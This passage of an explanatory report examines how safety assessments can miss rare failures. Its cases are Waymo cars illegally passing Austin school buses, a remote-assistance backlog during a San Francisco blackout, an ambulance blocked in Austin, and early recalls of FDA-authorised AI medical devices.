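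The district, however, could point to a known and repeated danger to children, who gain nothing from the service. Waymo reported that none of the violations had caused a collision. That is only partly reassuring, because 19 independent passes without a collision are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision chance as high as 15% per pass. A temporary suspension until Waymo could show that the fix worked seems more reasonable, since it would have done little harm, while further violations could have killed a child.

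### The violations continue

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the Austin count had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026. By then the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, was also looking into the incidents.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out its preliminary findings about one of them. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car came towards a bus that was picking up students on a road with a 35 mph limit. The weather was clear, and the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

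Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Across the district, drivers of all kinds commit a little over 7,000 such violations a year, according to School Transportation News. Waymo's 24 are a tiny fraction of that, but whether its cars behave better than people also depends on how often they meet stopped buses. Its cars would be doing worse than average if they made up one in 1,000 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but better than average if they made up one in 100.

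In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for every relevant test, the measures and criteria behind it, and the role of remote assistance. An assessor could ask for much the same information before a release.

Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*). In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

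That finding shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it doesn't rule out that the fix helped, because the period after it was longer and the fleet was growing. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the ten weeks before a fix and 25 in the 30 weeks after it, most would come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Waymo because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says its cars have had no school bus citations since March, which is encouraging, though a citation requires a camera or a witness.

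### What the case reveals about the assessment

Investigators have established what happened on 12 January and that violations continued after the fix. The explanation of the original fault comes from Waymo's own recall report. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed.

Waymo's review did not stop the August release, which had a serious fault in a foreseeable situation, since school buses are common and run on a timetable. Nobody outside the company knows whether Waymo tested the release with school buses. Its engineers may have tested the cars with buses but not in the positions that triggered the fault, or the reviewers may have seen a problem and judged it minor.

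The fault would also have been hard to find with some of the measures Waymo uses for approval. It caused no collisions, so a predicted collision rate might not have changed. Tests that begin with another road user's mistake would have missed it too, because the bus driver did nothing wrong. Of Waymo's twelve criteria, the one on traffic law was the most likely to catch it.

The incident of 12 January suggests a weakness in Waymo's remote assistance, although critics often treat the later violations as proof that the software fix was bad. The car stopped and waited until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer, so a perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented this violation. Waymo's tests before the fix may have been adequate for the driving software but too narrow for a service that includes remote assistants in Michigan. A safer design might require a second check before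 a remote answer can send a car past a bus. One incident can't show how often remote assistants make this mistake, and the causes of the other violations are not public.

Waymo's Safety Board, a senior body, considered the question of a recall on 2 December. Its review included figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Six months later, the Board considered the cars' trouble with freeway construction zones, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week afterwards, according to Waymo (2026). These filings are among the few public records of the Board's work, but they cover only its decisions after a failure, not the earlier approval that allowed the faulty version on the road.

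### Blocked streets and delayed ambulances

A driverless car can also fail without crashing. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked the streets, and the company suspended its service in the city.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

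Such a backlog builds quickly. Suppose 50 assistants can each answer three requests a minute, or 150 in total, and an outage raises demand from 30 requests a minute to 300. After ten minutes, 1,500 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait ten minutes. A test with one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem, so an assessor would have to test the cars and the staff together under the load of a citywide failure. A hospital has the same problem if a power cut makes all 20 of its robots call for a porter at once.

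In March 2026, a self-driving car blocked an ambulance at the scene of a shooting in Austin (Texas Tribune, 2026). The newspaper described the incident as the latest in a series of problems in the city, where self-driving cars had also held up traffic and ignored police officers. A federal warning in July 2026 about driverless cars and emergency responders was not limited to Austin.

Waymo's crash comparison would miss most of the harm that stranded cars cause. It counts a crash if another vehicle hits a stranded Waymo, but not if a cyclist swerves around the car and falls without touching it, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. Crash databases don't record patients who get worse in a delayed ambulance. Human drivers block ambulances too, but nobody has published a rate for these events that allows a comparison. Cities could start by recording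 how long each blockage lasts and whether an emergency vehicle was waiting.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Faults in medical AI have also come to light after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

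Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning a study of how well the device works with real patients or their data. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and often does not require such a study. A study could plausibly have caught some of the errors before the devices reached hospitals.

The link does not prove that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because their products are more widely used. If two devices have the same fault and each hospital has a 1% chance of noticing it in a year, the fault will almost certainly be noticed in a device used by 500 hospitals, but has only about a 5% chance of being noticed in one used by five. If the makers of widely used devices also skip validation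 more often, recalls and missing validation would go together even if validation made no difference.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because some correct minor faults and a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The makers may not have reported every study. A fairer test would compare errors per thousand uses among devices of the same type and age with similar sales.

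Even so, the early recalls are a reason for caution. A hospital that buys a newly authorised device without clinical validation may end up testing it on its own patients. The hospital can reasonably ask the maker for a study first, or run the device alongside its existing method for some months.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo's low injury rate is compatible with its school bus violations because they reflect different aspects of driving. A car can be much better than human drivers at intersections, which are common, and still be worse than a careful driver near school buses, which it seldom encounters.

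Suppose, using invented figures, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, wrongly passes one bus in 100, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 of those passes. In 271.3 million miles, the fleet would meet about 54,000 stopped buses and wrongly pass about 540, but the expected number of injured children would be only 0.5. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes over that distance, and chance alone could move that total by more than 20 in either direction. Even if the fault were ten times as common, nobody would detect it from the overall injury rate.

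The average is the better guide to whether replacing human drivers with these cars reduces injuries in the five cities, but it does not help a parent in Austin decide whether a child can safely cross in front of one of the cars. The people who benefit from fewer crashes at intersections are also mostly different from those at risk at the bus stop.

Waymo's supporters and critics disagree more deeply about what the repeated failure implies for hazards that have not yet appeared. Supporters can say that any large fleet will have some weak spots, and that the company finds and fixes them while total injuries stay low. Critics can reply that the same process approves how the cars respond to rarer and worse events, which bus cameras will not reveal in advance. The injury record backs the supporters on common crashes, but the critics have the stronger case on rare events, because 271.3 million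 miles include too few of them to test the process and the first school bus remedy did not fully work.

A fleet operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by recording, for each serious hazard, how often the system met it and how often it failed. For the hospital's robots, that means counting the oxygen tubes they avoid as well as the ones they snag.
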